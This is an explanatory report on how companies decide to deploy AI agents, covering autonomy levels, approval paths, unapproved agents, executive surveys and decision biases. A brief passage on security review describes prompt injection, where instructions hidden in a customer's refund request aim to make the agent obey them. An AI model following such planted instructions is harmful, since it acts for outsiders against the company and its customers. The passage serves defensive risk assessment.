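# How corporate boards and executives decide on deploying autonomous AI

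## What is decided when a company deploys an AI agent, and who decides

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions in other systems, whereas a simple chatbot only produces text. Companies use agents to answer customers, pay refunds, change software and move money. The company that uses an agent in its own business is the deployer, and the company that sells it the agent is the vendor. Some vendors train the underlying model themselves; others license it from an AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The work an agent takes over often requires authority to spend the company's money or speak in its name. Deploying the agent shifts some of that authority from employees to software, so the company needs to decide who may approve this shift and who is accountable for it afterwards.

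*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate such systems, found no standard definition of an agent. Of the two developers it quotes, OpenAI emphasizes the independent completion of tasks, and Anthropic emphasizes the model's control over its own steps and tools. Someone who has to approve a purchase can usually rely on a cruder test: whether the system can change anything outside the conversation. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the parts that make this possible. Like a chatbot, an agent has a model, instructions and often a memory. It also plans a series of steps and has tools that let it, for example, write to a database or make a payment. An agent that misreads a refund policy may therefore send money by mistake, while a chatbot making the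 same error would only give the customer a wrong answer, though that can also be costly.

### Degrees of autonomy

A hypothetical retailer handles 50,000 refund requests a month. Its employees read each customer's message, look up the order, check the returns policy, and pay or refuse. A vendor offers the retailer an agent to decide these requests. The agent could pay people who have no claim or refuse people who have one. The harm from either mistake would depend partly on how much the retailer lets the agent do before an employee steps in.

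| Degree of autonomy | What the agent does | What the employee does |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests | Recommends paying or refusing | Decides, and makes any payment |
| Acts after approval | Prepares the payment or refusal, and carries it out once someone agrees | Approves or rejects each one |
| Acts within limits | Settles requests up to a set amount and passes on the rest | Decides the requests above the limit |
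| Acts freely and reports afterwards | Settles every request and keeps a log | Reads the log, and can switch the agent off |

Engineers have long graded automation in this way. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlled undersea equipment. The four degrees in the table are close to IMDA's. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) has five, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

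Their main argument is that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. A company can require a very capable agent to ask before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. So even when a vendor says its latest model is much better, the retailer still has to decide how much the agent should do alone.

An agent's autonomy is also separate from its reach. IMDA uses the term "action-space" for the range of things an agent may do, meaning which systems it can enter and whether it can only read them or also change them. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs unsupervised all day but can use only a calculator. The retailer might reasonably worry more about an agent that needs approval for every payment but can open every customer's file. An authority limit caps what an agent may do without a person's approval. It can restrict the agent's autonomy,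 by setting a maximum payment, or its reach, by listing the systems it may use.

In daily use, the degrees of autonomy become hard to tell apart. Feng and colleagues worry about approvers who stop paying attention and sign off on whatever arrives, and IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well so far. An employee who has agreed with the agent several hundred times in a row may no longer read the requests. The retailer's agent, which is supposed to act only after approval, then in effect acts freely, though nobody decided that it should.

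### Board, executives and committees

Under the corporate governance principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, a company's board of directors guides strategy and monitors management, while the executives run the business. The principles apply both in countries where executives and outsiders sit together on one board and in countries where a supervisory board is separate from the management board.

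The board influences decisions it may never see by stating its risk appetite, which is the amount and kind of loss it will accept in pursuit of the company's aims. The retailer's board might accept some wrongly paid refunds in exchange for faster service, but no exposure of customers' payment details. It can set these limits without having heard of the refund agent, and the executives can then judge the vendor's offer against them.

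Boards do much of their preparation in committees, small groups of directors who examine a subject such as audit or risk and report back to the full board, which normally remains responsible for the result. (An executive committee is usually a meeting of the chief executive and other senior managers, and is part of management.) Certain committee seats often go to independent directors, whom the company does not employ and who have no significant financial, family or other close tie to it or its managers. However, the OECD points out that these directors typically see less of the company's information than its managers do. On a technical subject, they depend heavily on what those managers choose to tell them.

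Directors and officers have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty towards the company. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, this includes a duty to oversee central risks, known as the Caremark duty. Under US securities law, information is material if a reasonable investor would be likely to consider it important, and disclosure rules mainly concern material information. A single refund agent would rarely be material at a large retailer, but heavy dependence on agents across the whole business could be.

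The consultancy EY says in *How boards can lead in a world remade by AI* that AI leaves the board's fundamental oversight duties unchanged. Managers assign responsibility for the quality of AI-enabled work, and directors oversee how they do it. Sharma describes a more direct role for the board in *From systems of record to systems of trust*, an opinion piece for the World Economic Forum, arguing that boards are handing decision rights to machines and are voting, "often blindly", on where human judgement ends. Sharma seems right about decision rights but probably overstates the board's part in voting, at least for an ordinary agent, which executives can approve without a vote of the directors. IMDA's guidance puts board members, top executives and department heads into a single group of "key decision makers", who set the goals, the permitted uses and the limits on data, and it leaves each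 company to divide the work within that group.

### One proposal's way through the company

Practice varies, but IMDA's guidance and PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026), a guide for directors by a consultancy that sells them advice, together suggest a plausible way for a company to decide on deploying the refund agent. Both offer opinions about good practice rather than measured results.

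The proposal starts in the business unit. The head of customer service wants shorter waiting times and lower costs, has seen the vendor's demonstration, and writes a case for buying the agent. At this stage the request tends to read "approve the refund agent", which combines several decisions. Someone has to separate out which requests the agent will handle, how much autonomy it will have, which systems it can access, and which manager will oversee it.

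A product or IT team turns that into a design. IMDA advises giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires. The refund agent has to read orders and send money back to the card used for payment, but it does not need to change a customer's bank details or browse the web.

Security staff then ask how someone could abuse the agent. A stranger can put instructions in a refund request, hoping the model will follow them as if they came from the retailer. This attack is called prompt injection. IMDA recommends tracing where such untrusted text can travel inside the system and what it could trigger along the way. Lawyers review consumer and privacy law and the contract, particularly the vendor's guarantees on performance, security and data handling. In IMDA's view, deployers remain accountable for what their agents do, so the contract does not relieve the retailer of responsibility. If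 the contract leaves gaps, IMDA advises the company to reconsider whether the deployment fits its tolerance for risk. IMDA revised the framework on 20 May 2026. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the new version adds case studies and covers agents bought from third parties.

The proposal's risk tier determines how far up the company it goes next. PwC warns that using a single process for every use of AI creates bottlenecks, and suggests sorting uses by criteria such as sensitive data, exposure to outsiders, autonomous action and business impact. A tool that summarises internal meetings might need only a department head's approval. The refund agent would be in a higher tier at most companies because it handles customer data, deals with the public and moves money. IMDA counts payments among the irreversible actions that call for a human checkpoint.

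The executive committee can refuse the proposal, approve it, or approve a more limited version, such as an agent that only makes suggestions for its first few months. Some risk remains after any review, and at this step someone accepts it on the company's behalf. Sharma's demand that a named executive own the consequences of an agent's actions applies here. If no executive is named, customer service can later say that security cleared the agent, and security can say that it only checked for attacks.

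The board may hear of all this as one line in a quarterly report. PwC recommends that directors receive additional reporting on the uses that create the greatest exposure, and an agent that falls outside the stated risk appetite should go to them before launch. Otherwise, directors are responsible for knowing that an approval process exists and that proposals go through it.

### Agents that nobody approved

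Some deployments never go through this process because nobody proposes them. For example, a vendor may add agent features to software the company already has. On March 30, 2026, the customer-service software firm Zendesk (2026) announced that from late April its existing plans would include functions it had sold as an add-on, such as multi-step procedures and connections to outside systems. It told customers they didn't need to do anything immediately. The change gives customers access, but they still have to set up an agent before it does anything. Zendesk also said it would retire its older bots in December 2026, so customers who used them had to decide before then what to do. At a company like the retailer, an administrator could make that choice as routine maintenance.

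Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations, planned something similar. Semjonova reports in *Salesforce to Auto-Enable Agentforce in Winter '27* that the company planned to start switching on its agent-building platform for existing customers in the first week of September 2026. Here too, the change makes agents easier to build but does not start any running, and administrators can still turn the platform off. It does remove a small step in which someone had to approve turning the platform on.

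A vendor can also change an agent after a company has fully reviewed it. GitHub announced in *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026) that from August 26 new models in its coding assistant would be on by default for business customers, who could opt out with a single setting. A company that tested the assistant with one model could find its programmers using another. Feng and colleagues propose giving agents certificates of autonomy, which would need renewal whenever the model, the tools or the operating environment changed. Companies could apply the same rule to their own approvals, though they would have to decide which changes are too small to require renewal.

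Employees can also introduce agents. A member of the refund team who is tired of copying order numbers can connect an AI tool to the mailbox and the order system in an afternoon. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) reports a survey in which 82% of organisations had found, within a year, at least one agent or automated workflow unknown to their security or IT staff, although 68% said they had high visibility. Token Security, a security vendor with an interest in that result, was a partner in the survey, and the count does not separate trivial scripts from agents that can spend money. Still, the result suggests that a company's list of its agents is likely to be incomplete. Sharma considers unsupervised internal automation the primary risk, ahead of vendors' AI, but offers no figures, and the vendors' notices of 2026 are a reason to doubt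 that ranking. PwC advises managers to keep an inventory that covers AI built in-house, AI inside purchased software and the tools employees use.

A pilot that becomes permanent is harder to spot because somebody did approve it. Suppose the retailer lets the agent suggest decisions on one product category for three months. It does well, so the team adds a second category, then lets the agent pay small claims without asking. When two employees leave, nobody replaces them. A year later the agent decides most refunds, and the retailer no longer has the staff to take the work back. Each step was minor, and the executive committee approved only the first. IMDA sensibly recommends a gradual rollout with monitoring, but a gradual rollout can also widen the agent's authority without anyone deciding that it should. The original approval can guard against this by setting an end date for the pilot and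 stating who may widen the agent's authority.

### A good decision and a good result

People judging an agent's deployment easily confuse how well the decision was made with how well it turned out. Suppose the retailer tests the agent on past requests, caps its payments and monitors the results, but a gang finds a new kind of fraud that the agent misses and the former staff would have missed too. The retailer loses money, though its decision may have been sound. If it instead approves the agent based on the vendor's demonstration, sets no cap and has a year without trouble, it was lucky. Executives who take that year as proof of their judgement will probably approve the next agent the same way.

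The OECD applies this distinction to litigation in its principles. It recommends protecting directors and managers when a decision fails, provided they made it diligently, in good faith, on an informed basis and without conflicts of interest. Otherwise, people who expect punishment for every bad result will avoid risks that are worth taking for the company. Judging an approval by this standard requires knowing what the executives had in front of them when they gave it, including the test results, the limits they set and any objections from security or legal staff.

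Results still count as evidence, but the launch of one agent is a single event, so its success or failure is weak evidence of the quality of the approval. The agent's own decisions provide more evidence, because it handles 50,000 requests a month and checking a sample of them soon shows how often it errs. The retailer can use those figures to decide whether to continue, and it makes that decision again each time it reviews them. If wrongful refusals had risen for three months and the retailer left the agent running unchanged, that would be a poor decision however careful the original approval had been.

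## How large companies approve and oversee AI agents today

The guidance from IMDA and PwC describes how an approval should run. There is less evidence of what companies actually do, and most of it comes from surveys of executives and directors about their own organisations. Four surveys published in 2026 are the most useful. IBM (2026) asked executives in Europe and the Middle East about AI incidents and responsibility for agents. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) reports US directors' answers about their own boards. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) covers senior staff around the world who work on AI projects. The yearly survey by the US National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD, 2026) covers board practice.

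| Survey | Who answered | When | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | 14–24 September 2026 | Sells AI technology and consulting |
| PwC | About 600 directors of US public companies | Published September 2026 | Sells advice to companies and boards |
| Deloitte | 3,235 senior staff in 24 countries, all at organisations that already use AI daily | August–September 2025 | Sells advice to companies and boards |
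| NACD | 192 people who serve on or support public company boards, 92% of them independent directors | Published July 2026 | Membership body for directors |

Deloitte's report came out in January 2026, but its answers were collected about a year before IBM's, which is a long time in this field.

### Who answers for an agent

In IBM's survey, 98% of executives said their organisation had assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, and 26% said it had a board committee devoted to AI. The first figure is probably so high because executives could answer yes even if the board had only added AI to its audit committee's list of subjects. They agreed much less on which role is accountable for harm an agent causes. Only 17% chose the most common answer, the chief information officer or chief technology officer.

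The figure is weaker evidence of a gap in accountability than IBM suggests, because it shows only that companies differ from one another, and they may have good reasons to. A bank could make its head of payments answerable for a payment agent, a retailer could make its head of customer service answerable for a refund agent, and both could be clear about who is responsible. It would be worrying if a company had named nobody, or if two of its executives would each name the other, but a count of the most common job title can't detect either problem.

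A better reason for concern is that the person who answers for an agent may not control it. In a separate study of 2,000 technology chiefs, which IBM (2026) reported in June, two-thirds said they answer for AI systems they do not fully control, and 70% said business teams deploy technology faster than the IT department can track. The survey ran from January to April 2026 and covered 33 countries and territories, according to Frontier Enterprise's *CIOs, CTOs face growing AI control gap as enterprise deployment scales*. In November, IBM (2026) found a similar problem among chief AI officers, few of whom control the investment decisions. These respondents have an interest in the result, because reporting too little control helps them argue for more. Still, the complaint fits how companies buy agents. At the hypothetical retailer, customer service might choose, pay for and configure the refund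 agent, and the technology chief might then have to explain its mistakes to the board.

### After an incident

Four in five executives in IBM's September survey said an AI incident had reached their board or top executives in the past year. Of those organisations, 40%, or roughly a third of the whole sample, changed their AI governance policy or framework in response.

IBM's definition of an incident includes agent failures, exposed data, wrong decisions based on AI and security breaches. It also counts incidents that reached any top executive, even if they went no further than the technology chief. The 80% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many companies suffered serious harm or how many boards heard about an incident. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, adds that escalating a problem is different from solving it,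 and that a company with an unchanged policy may still have acted.

The 40% counts companies that changed their AI policy, whether or not they fixed the problem. Suppose the refund agent pays several hundred people twice. The retailer could lower the payment cap, fix the connection to the order system and retrain the staff who check the log without changing its AI policy, which would put it in the other 60%. Another company could add a paragraph to its policy, leave its agent as it was, and be in the 40%. Without knowing what went wrong in each case, nobody can tell whether 40% is too low.

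### When deployment outruns the rules

IBM also asked organisations what they do when they want to deploy AI before their governance and compliance rules are ready. 56% said they go ahead within agreed risk limits while the rules catch up, and 33% said they wait.

Carrying on can be reasonable if the risk limits are meaningful. A retailer that sets a low cap on the refunds its agent can issue, for example, can learn a good deal from using it while the lawyers are still drafting, and waiting has drawbacks too. But only 37% of the organisations have a formal, board-reviewed estimate of the financial risk that gaps in their AI governance create. Even if all of those were among the 56% that said they were carrying on "within agreed risk limits", at least 19% of the sample would be doing so without such an estimate. They may have other kinds of limits, such as a list of systems the agent cannot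 enter. However, most executives would like to give that answer, so the 56% figure may be too high.

Most organisations say they govern agents differently from generative AI tools, with 54% using a separate framework and a further 38% using the same framework with extra controls. Yet only 37% say their governance can grow with the number of agents, while 75% expect agents to have some autonomy over decisions by 2027. When asked what they would need by then to manage agents that act without approval at each step, 33% chose contracts or laws that define the vendor's liability, 32% chose thresholds for handing a case to a person, 30% chose live monitoring and logs, and 29% chose a way to halt all agents at once. These low figures are hard to interpret, because an executive who did not choose the halt switch may think it unnecessary or may already have one.

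Oversight of vendors looks weaker. Of the executives, 54% admit to gaps in their governance of AI used by suppliers and partners. Only 21% monitor third-party AI risk continuously, and 13% require independent assurance or certification. A company that reviews each vendor once a year would probably miss a change like GitHub's new default models.

Regulation seems to determine how quickly companies act in some places. In the EU, 41% of executives are speeding up governance spending before the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems take effect in December 2027. In Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, 61% cite national AI strategies as a driver.

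Other surveys give lower figures for readiness. Deloitte found that 21% of companies have a "mature" model for governing agents, and in IBM's June study 11% of technology chiefs called themselves completely prepared for the scale of agent deployment. Much of the spread, from 11% to 37%, may come from the wording, since "completely prepared" is a stronger claim than "designed to scale". Respondents also grade themselves, so a careless company may rate itself higher than a cautious one. One AI leader told Deloitte's interviewers that the company had no clear inventory of the AI tools and models it was running because teams had built them without central tracking, a detail that is arguably more informative than any of the percentages.

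### What directors say about their own boards

In PwC's survey, 71% of directors said their board needs stronger AI skills to oversee the company well, more than twice the share for any other skill. Each director could pick up to three skills, so those who chose AI did not necessarily consider it the most important.

Directors' worries follow a similar pattern. They could again choose up to three, and 69% picked cybersecurity, data privacy or intellectual property, 44% picked large investments without clear returns, and 35% picked overreliance on AI outputs that weakens human judgement. The first share is higher partly because that option combines three worries. Overreliance is arguably the risk most relevant to decisions about agents, since it can turn an approval step into a formality. But none of these questions mentions agents, and a director thinking of chatbots might reasonably rank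 the risks differently from one thinking of software that pays refunds.

When recruiting, 81% of directors consider fit with the board's culture very important, while 27% say the same of specialised expertise in areas such as AI, cybersecurity or sustainability. PwC sees a mismatch between the problem boards diagnose and the people they look for. That is plausible, but the two figures alone don't establish it, because directors rated each criterion separately and didn't have to choose between them. Boards can also hire advisers for technical questions, but advisers can't make up for a director who works badly with colleagues. A further result, on what boards do in practice, gives PwC's reading more support. Of the 55% of directors who want at least one colleague replaced, only 36% say their board considers skill gaps when planning for successors, which suggests that many boards notice a gap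 but don't fill it.

Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) examines how boards try to close gaps in their knowledge of AI. It reports a survey of 92 public companies, conducted in March and April 2026 with the Society for Corporate Governance, which represents corporate secretaries and other governance staff. Over the previous six months, 77% of boards had learned about AI from management briefings, 26% had heard from outside experts, and 14% had considered AI expertise in recruiting directors. Only 69 companies answered this question, so the figures are rough. But the difference between 77% and 26% is large, and it means that directors mostly learn about AI from the managers whose proposals they have to judge. This may make it hard for them to notice what a proposal leaves out.

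Directors seem to sense this. PwC's *Governing what's next* (2026), a summary of the same directors survey, reports that 82% see room to improve the materials their boards receive, and 81% say they could challenge management more effectively on strategy. NACD's *Survey Analysis* (2026) on risk likewise finds gaps between how boards discuss risk and the information they need. The latest NACD survey has less on AI because it concentrates on strategy, risk and the workforce. Its most relevant result, in NACD's *Survey Analysis* (2026) on human capital, is that fewer than half of boards have reviewed how AI and related changes will affect the company's talent and its readiness to carry out plans. NACD's most recent figure on time spent on AI is from its *Survey Analysis* (2025), in which more than 62% of directors said the full board sets aside agenda time for it.

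### Why the figures disagree

Estimates of how many companies use AI agents vary widely, depending on what counts as use. In IBM's survey, 35% of companies run them in production. When Deloitte asked about the extent of use, 25% of respondents said none, 52% said minimal, and 23% said moderate or more. By that survey, 75% of companies use agents if minimal use counts, or 23% if it doesn't.

Differing definitions account for much of this. "In production" should exclude pilots, while "minimal usage" presumably includes them. Executives may also define "agent" differently. One may count a chatbot that can look up an order, while another may count only software that acts unattended.

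The samples also differ. IBM excluded organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, and Deloitte excluded those that don't use AI daily, so neither figure describes companies in general. Deloitte also included only people involved in their organisation's AI work, who may know more about it than their colleagues but may also view it more favourably.

Even the same survey can give very different results from one quarter to the next. The consultancy KPMG polls about 130 US executives every quarter. Vishnyakova (2026) reports in *Context Engineering* that the share who had deployed agents rose from 11% in early 2025 to 42% in the third quarter, then fell to 26% in the fourth. With so few respondents, chance alone can move a figure by about eight points in either direction, but a fall of 16 points is probably too large to be chance. Vishnyakova attributes it to leaders moving from pilots to more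 robust systems. If so, the fall may be partly due to some executives no longer counting their pilots as deployment.

Survey findings about boards depend on who answers. PwC found that 40% of directors use AI in their oversight role, but when Deloitte asked mainly corporate secretaries and lawyers whether directors used AI for meetings, 71% didn't know. In PwC and The Conference Board's *Board effectiveness* (2026), a survey of 523 top executives, 41% rated their board excellent or good. Among those who rarely deal with the board, only 17% said the same, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026), a summary of the same research. The executives closest to the board may be better informed, or more reluctant to criticise it. In BCG's *Split Decisions* (2026), boards were confident that they understood AI, but chief executives were less convinced.

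The Cloud Security Alliance's survey found agents that companies had not known about. Even an honest, senior executive cannot report such an agent until the company discovers it, so surveys may undercount small unapproved agents even while they overcount ambitious pilots.

IBM, PwC and Deloitte all sell help with adopting and governing AI, and a finding that adoption is outpacing governance helps them sell both. There is no sign that any of them invented a number, but their commercial interest is more likely to affect their choice of questions and headlines. Deloitte's overview says that 74% of companies "plan to deploy" agents within two years. The underlying question asked how extensively companies expected to use agents, and 74% expected at least moderate use, when 75% already had some. PwC's summary says that 39% of directors who want a colleague replaced cite insufficient expertise as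 the "primary reason", but the question let them select every reason that applied.

### Good practice and good decisions

Two retailers could give identical answers to IBM's survey even if they vetted their AI agents very differently. Suppose both have assigned AI risk to the board, reported an incident to top executives and changed their policy afterwards, and deploy within agreed risk limits. The first tested its refund agent on a year of past requests, found that it refused too many valid claims from customers who wrote in poor English, and limited it to making suggestions until the vendor fixed the fault. The second only watched a demonstration before signing the contract.

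None of these surveys measures the quality of decisions. Respondents could not easily report it even if asked, because few people think their own approvals were careless. The surveys also omit proposals that companies rejected, so they don't show whether the review process ever refuses anything.

Some sponsors try to get around this by linking governance to results. Protiviti and BoardProspects' *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026), a press release from a consulting firm and a network for directors, reports significantly higher returns on AI at organisations whose boards discuss it regularly. BriefGlance's *The AI Dividend* (2026) gives the sample as 772 directors and executives. IBM's June study also links control built into AI systems to stronger performance. In both cases, the better results could be the cause, because a company whose AI projects are making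 money has more to discuss at board meetings and more to spend on controls. A well-run company might also have both good governance and good results for reasons unrelated to AI.

Records of approval decisions would provide better evidence. A researcher could sample proposals from several companies, including rejected ones, read the test results and objections that the approvers saw, and compare the limits they set with the errors the agents later made. Companies have little reason to show these records to outsiders, since they could help someone sue the company. But an internal auditor could do the same study within one company, and a board could ask for it.

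## What pushes directors and executives to deploy or hold back

People who approve an AI agent usually have a personal stake in the outcome. An executive may lose a bonus if returns on AI are weak, or lose their job after an embarrassing failure. Consultancies and vendors have surveyed executives about these pressures. The more careful research on how managers judge risk mostly predates AI agents and deals with other investments, so applying it here requires some inference.

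### Fear of falling behind

In a March 2026 BCG survey, 61% of chief executives agreed with the statement "My board is rushing AI transformation", and more than half wanted boards to better understand the gap between AI hype and reality. Some directors wanted their chief executives to be more enthusiastic, and one wished they would "be more bullish on the transformational potential". The survey covered 351 chief executives and 274 directors of companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue, and about three-quarters of respondents came from private companies.

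BCG suggests that some of the pressure to deploy comes from ignorance, because directors who know little about AI may be afraid of missing out. Three-quarters of directors rated their understanding of AI as level with or ahead of their peers', 23% rated it as behind, and 2% were uncertain. Of the uncertain directors, 40% said their company was moving too slowly, 40% called its pace inconsistent, and 20% were satisfied.

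The evidence for this is very weak. Two percent of 274 directors is about five people, and the 40, 40 and 20 percent split matches five people dividing two, two and one. BCG may have also counted as uncertain some of the directors who felt behind their peers, which would make the group larger, but its chart does not indicate that. The chart also gives no figure for confident directors to compare with the 40%. Even a large sample would not establish the cause, because a director whose company really is behind may know less about AI and still be right to complain. BCG found that frustration with the pace was highest among those with a permissive view of governance, which could mean that attitudes to risk matter more than ignorance.

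The 61% figure is more reliable, but it only shows what one group thinks of the other, and nobody measured whether the companies were moving too fast. A chief executive who will be blamed if a project fails may think a reasonable pace is too fast, while a director who never sees the work of connecting an agent to old systems may think it is too slow. BCG does not say whether its directors and chief executives came from the same companies.

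At least one of the survey's figures is also in doubt. On BCG's website, the share of chief executives who think boards overestimate AI's capabilities is 63% in a chart caption but "more than one-third" in the text beside it. Morrison's summary for the Society for Corporate Governance, *Survey Highlights Growing Disconnect Between CEOs & Boards on AI*, gives 35%.

BCG sells advice on AI, so it benefits from finding that leaders disagree about AI or don't understand it. As a remedy, it suggests that chief executives personally teach their boards about AI. But Deloitte found that most boards already learn about AI from management, so this could leave directors better informed but no more independent of management.

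Few chief executives say that fear drives their own decisions. BCG's yearly AI Radar survey, published as *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), asked 640 of them how they felt about investing in AI. In the UK, 26% said they were under pressure to act or risk falling behind, compared with 23% in the US and only 3% in India. Many more were confident that AI would pay off, from 44% in the UK to 76% in India. These answers probably understate the fear, since it is easier to say that a board is panicking than to admit to it oneself. The *Global AI Confessions Report* (2026) from Dataiku, which sells software for building and governing AI, drew on a poll of 900 chief executives, 56% of whom said their competitors had stronger AI strategies.

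### Pay and job security

In AI Radar, 72% of chief executives called themselves the main decision maker on AI. If they are right, an impatient board influences AI decisions mostly through the goals it sets for the chief executive. BCG asked in its March survey how much of a chief executive's performance evaluation depends on consistently meeting targets for the return on AI. Chief executives put it at 35% on average, and directors at 27%.

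Both figures are estimates, and BCG did not check them against pay contracts. If the directors are right, chief executives feel more pressure than their boards intended. Even 27% is a large share for one technology. BCG also did not ask how much of the evaluation depends on avoiding harm from AI, which matters at least as much for an agent. A chief executive whose bonus depends on this year's savings from the refund agent, but not on next year's complaints, has a reason to launch it early.

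Worry about job security may add to the pressure. Half of the chief executives in BCG's AI Radar said their job stability depended on "getting AI investments and strategy right by 2026". BCG's press release (2026) made a stronger claim, that they believe their jobs are on the line "if AI does not pay off". The two differ, since getting the strategy right could include turning down a bad agent. Dataiku reports that 80% of chief executives consider their job at risk by the end of 2026, up from 74% a year earlier.

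Other BCG research suggests that chief executives feel less pressure over AI. Michelman (2026), in *AI Isn't Keeping CEOs Up at Night*, reports that getting bottom-line value from AI ranked ninth among 11 possible causes of stress for chief executives, well below growth, costs and the board's expectations. Only about a quarter felt high pressure from stakeholders to deliver that value within six months. Michelman expects the pressure to grow as boards start measuring results. Until then, the ranking is probably a better guide than the questions about job security, because it compared AI with other causes of stress, while those questions mentioned only AI and the respondent's job, which encourages people to say yes.

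Technology chiefs may feel the pressure more directly. In a poll of 600 chief information officers for Dataiku's *The 7 Career-Making AI Decisions for CIOs in 2026* (2026), 85% expected their pay to depend on measurable AI results. The same share said that trouble explaining or tracing what an AI system did had already delayed or stopped projects before they went live. According to Malaysian Business, 51% of the chief executives in Dataiku's other poll had delayed major AI projects because of uncertainty about regulation, up from 37% a year earlier. So the executives who report the most pressure to deliver also often report holding back, which makes sense if they expect more blame for a visible failure than credit for a saving. However, Dataiku sells products that address these obstacles, so it has an interest in finding them.

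### Overconfidence

The directors' ratings of their own knowledge are weak evidence of overconfidence. Only 30% placed themselves ahead of most peers and 23% placed themselves behind, which could happen even if every director judged correctly. An experiment can test for overconfidence more directly.

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment with about 300 managers and executives. Each saw a recent chart of the share price of Nvidia, the maker of AI chips, and privately forecast what the price would be in a month. The researchers then randomly assigned some to discuss the share in small groups and the others to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Everyone then made a second forecast.

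Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, reports that executives who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those in discussion groups lowered theirs by $2.20. The ChatGPT users also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence, and the discussion groups became less likely to. A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while the discussion groups' proved more accurate. Çelebi doesn't report how large the changes in confidence or accuracy were.

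The accuracy result is weaker than it sounds because it depends on a single number, Nvidia's price on one day. All 300 participants were forecasting that same number, so their forecasts don't amount to 300 separate tests. If Nvidia's price had soared that month, the same revisions would have made the ChatGPT users more accurate than the discussion groups.

The change in optimism doesn't depend on how the share price moved, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much at the start. But the people with ChatGPT also had nobody to talk to, so some of the gap may come from the missing conversation rather than from AI. The decimals are also a crude measure, because anyone who copies a figure from a chatbot copies its decimals.

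Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT projected Nvidia's past rise into the future and that its detailed answers impressed people, whereas peers restrained one another. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for the first explanation. When asked directly for forecasts, language models extended recent trends too far, were too optimistic overall, and gave ranges that were too narrow. The ChatGPT model in the Nvidia experiment had no live market data, so a current assistant that can look things up might do better.

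The experiment was about share prices, so it applies only indirectly to approving an agent. It is most relevant when an executive asks a chatbot whether a vendor's forecast of savings is realistic and treats a long, fluent reply as confirmation. Many directors could do something similar, since 40% of those in PwC's survey use AI in their oversight role. The researchers recommend getting an AI's view first and then debating it with colleagues. That seems sensible, but no group in the experiment did both.

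### Targets and the feeling of control

In decision theory, someone weighing a risky choice considers the value and probability of each outcome. March and Shapira (1987), in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, reviewed research on executives and found that they pay little attention to probability estimates and that their decisions depend heavily on which performance target they are watching. Executives also distinguish sharply between taking risks, which they tend to believe they can control through skill, and gambling, where they could only wait for the result.

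If the same is true of agents, a vendor's error rate will influence approvals less than it should. The hypothetical retailer handles 50,000 refund requests a month, so a 1% error rate means 500 wrong decisions and a 3% rate means 1,500. An executive committee might consider both rates "low" and spend most of its meeting on one dramatic possibility, such as a thief draining an account through the agent. PwC's ranking of directors' worries is compatible with this, since it puts cybersecurity and privacy well above overreliance on AI.

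The point about targets implies that a customer-service department that is missing its cost target would be more willing to deploy the agent than one that has met its target, even if their test results were identical. Other research has found much the same pattern in companies, except that managers below target tend to avoid risks that could ruin the business. That caution would do little to stop a retailer from buying a refund agent, because no single refund could ruin the company.

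The distinction between risk-taking and gambling suggests that executives will feel at ease with an agent once it has an approval step, a log and a named owner. Cambridge Judge Business School (2016) describes a research review that concluded managers tend to think the world is more controllable and predictable than it is. Controls reduce risk when they work, but it is a mistake to rely on one that nobody has tested. In AI Radar, 41% of executives named a lack of control over, or understanding of, AI decisions among their top three concerns, down seven percentage points from the year before. The drop may reflect misplaced comfort, but experience and better tools could also explain it.

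Banks provide the best evidence on what happens when a company puts someone in charge of a risk. After 2000, many large US banks appointed a chief risk officer, partly to satisfy regulators. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) found that these banks then held more new and complex derivatives. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or a borrower's ability to repay. According to the University of Toronto, the study covered the 157 largest US banks from 1995 to 2010, and those with a chief risk officer made more use of the riskiest derivatives but not of the safer, traditional kinds.

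Pernell and colleagues give two reasons why appointing a risk officer might lead a bank to take more risk. Risk officers wanted to show that they could increase profits, so they favoured derivatives. Their appointment also led trading desk managers to watch their own risks less closely, which the researchers call "organizational licensing". Only the second effect would support the idea that people relax once someone else is in charge. They can't fully separate the two effects, and banks already planning to take more risk may have been more likely to hire a risk officer.

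A later study, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), avoids part of that problem by using the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US law that required banks above a certain size to have a risk committee on the board and the largest to have a chief risk officer as well. It covered 94 banks over 2005–2015 and compared those the law forced to change with those that already complied or fell below the size limits. Neither the committee nor the officer had a clear effect on risk, measured from movements in the banks' share prices, though one of the study's two methods gave weak evidence that the officer increased it. The study also cites research by Ellul and Yerramilli, who found that a strong and independent risk function can reduce a bank's exposure.

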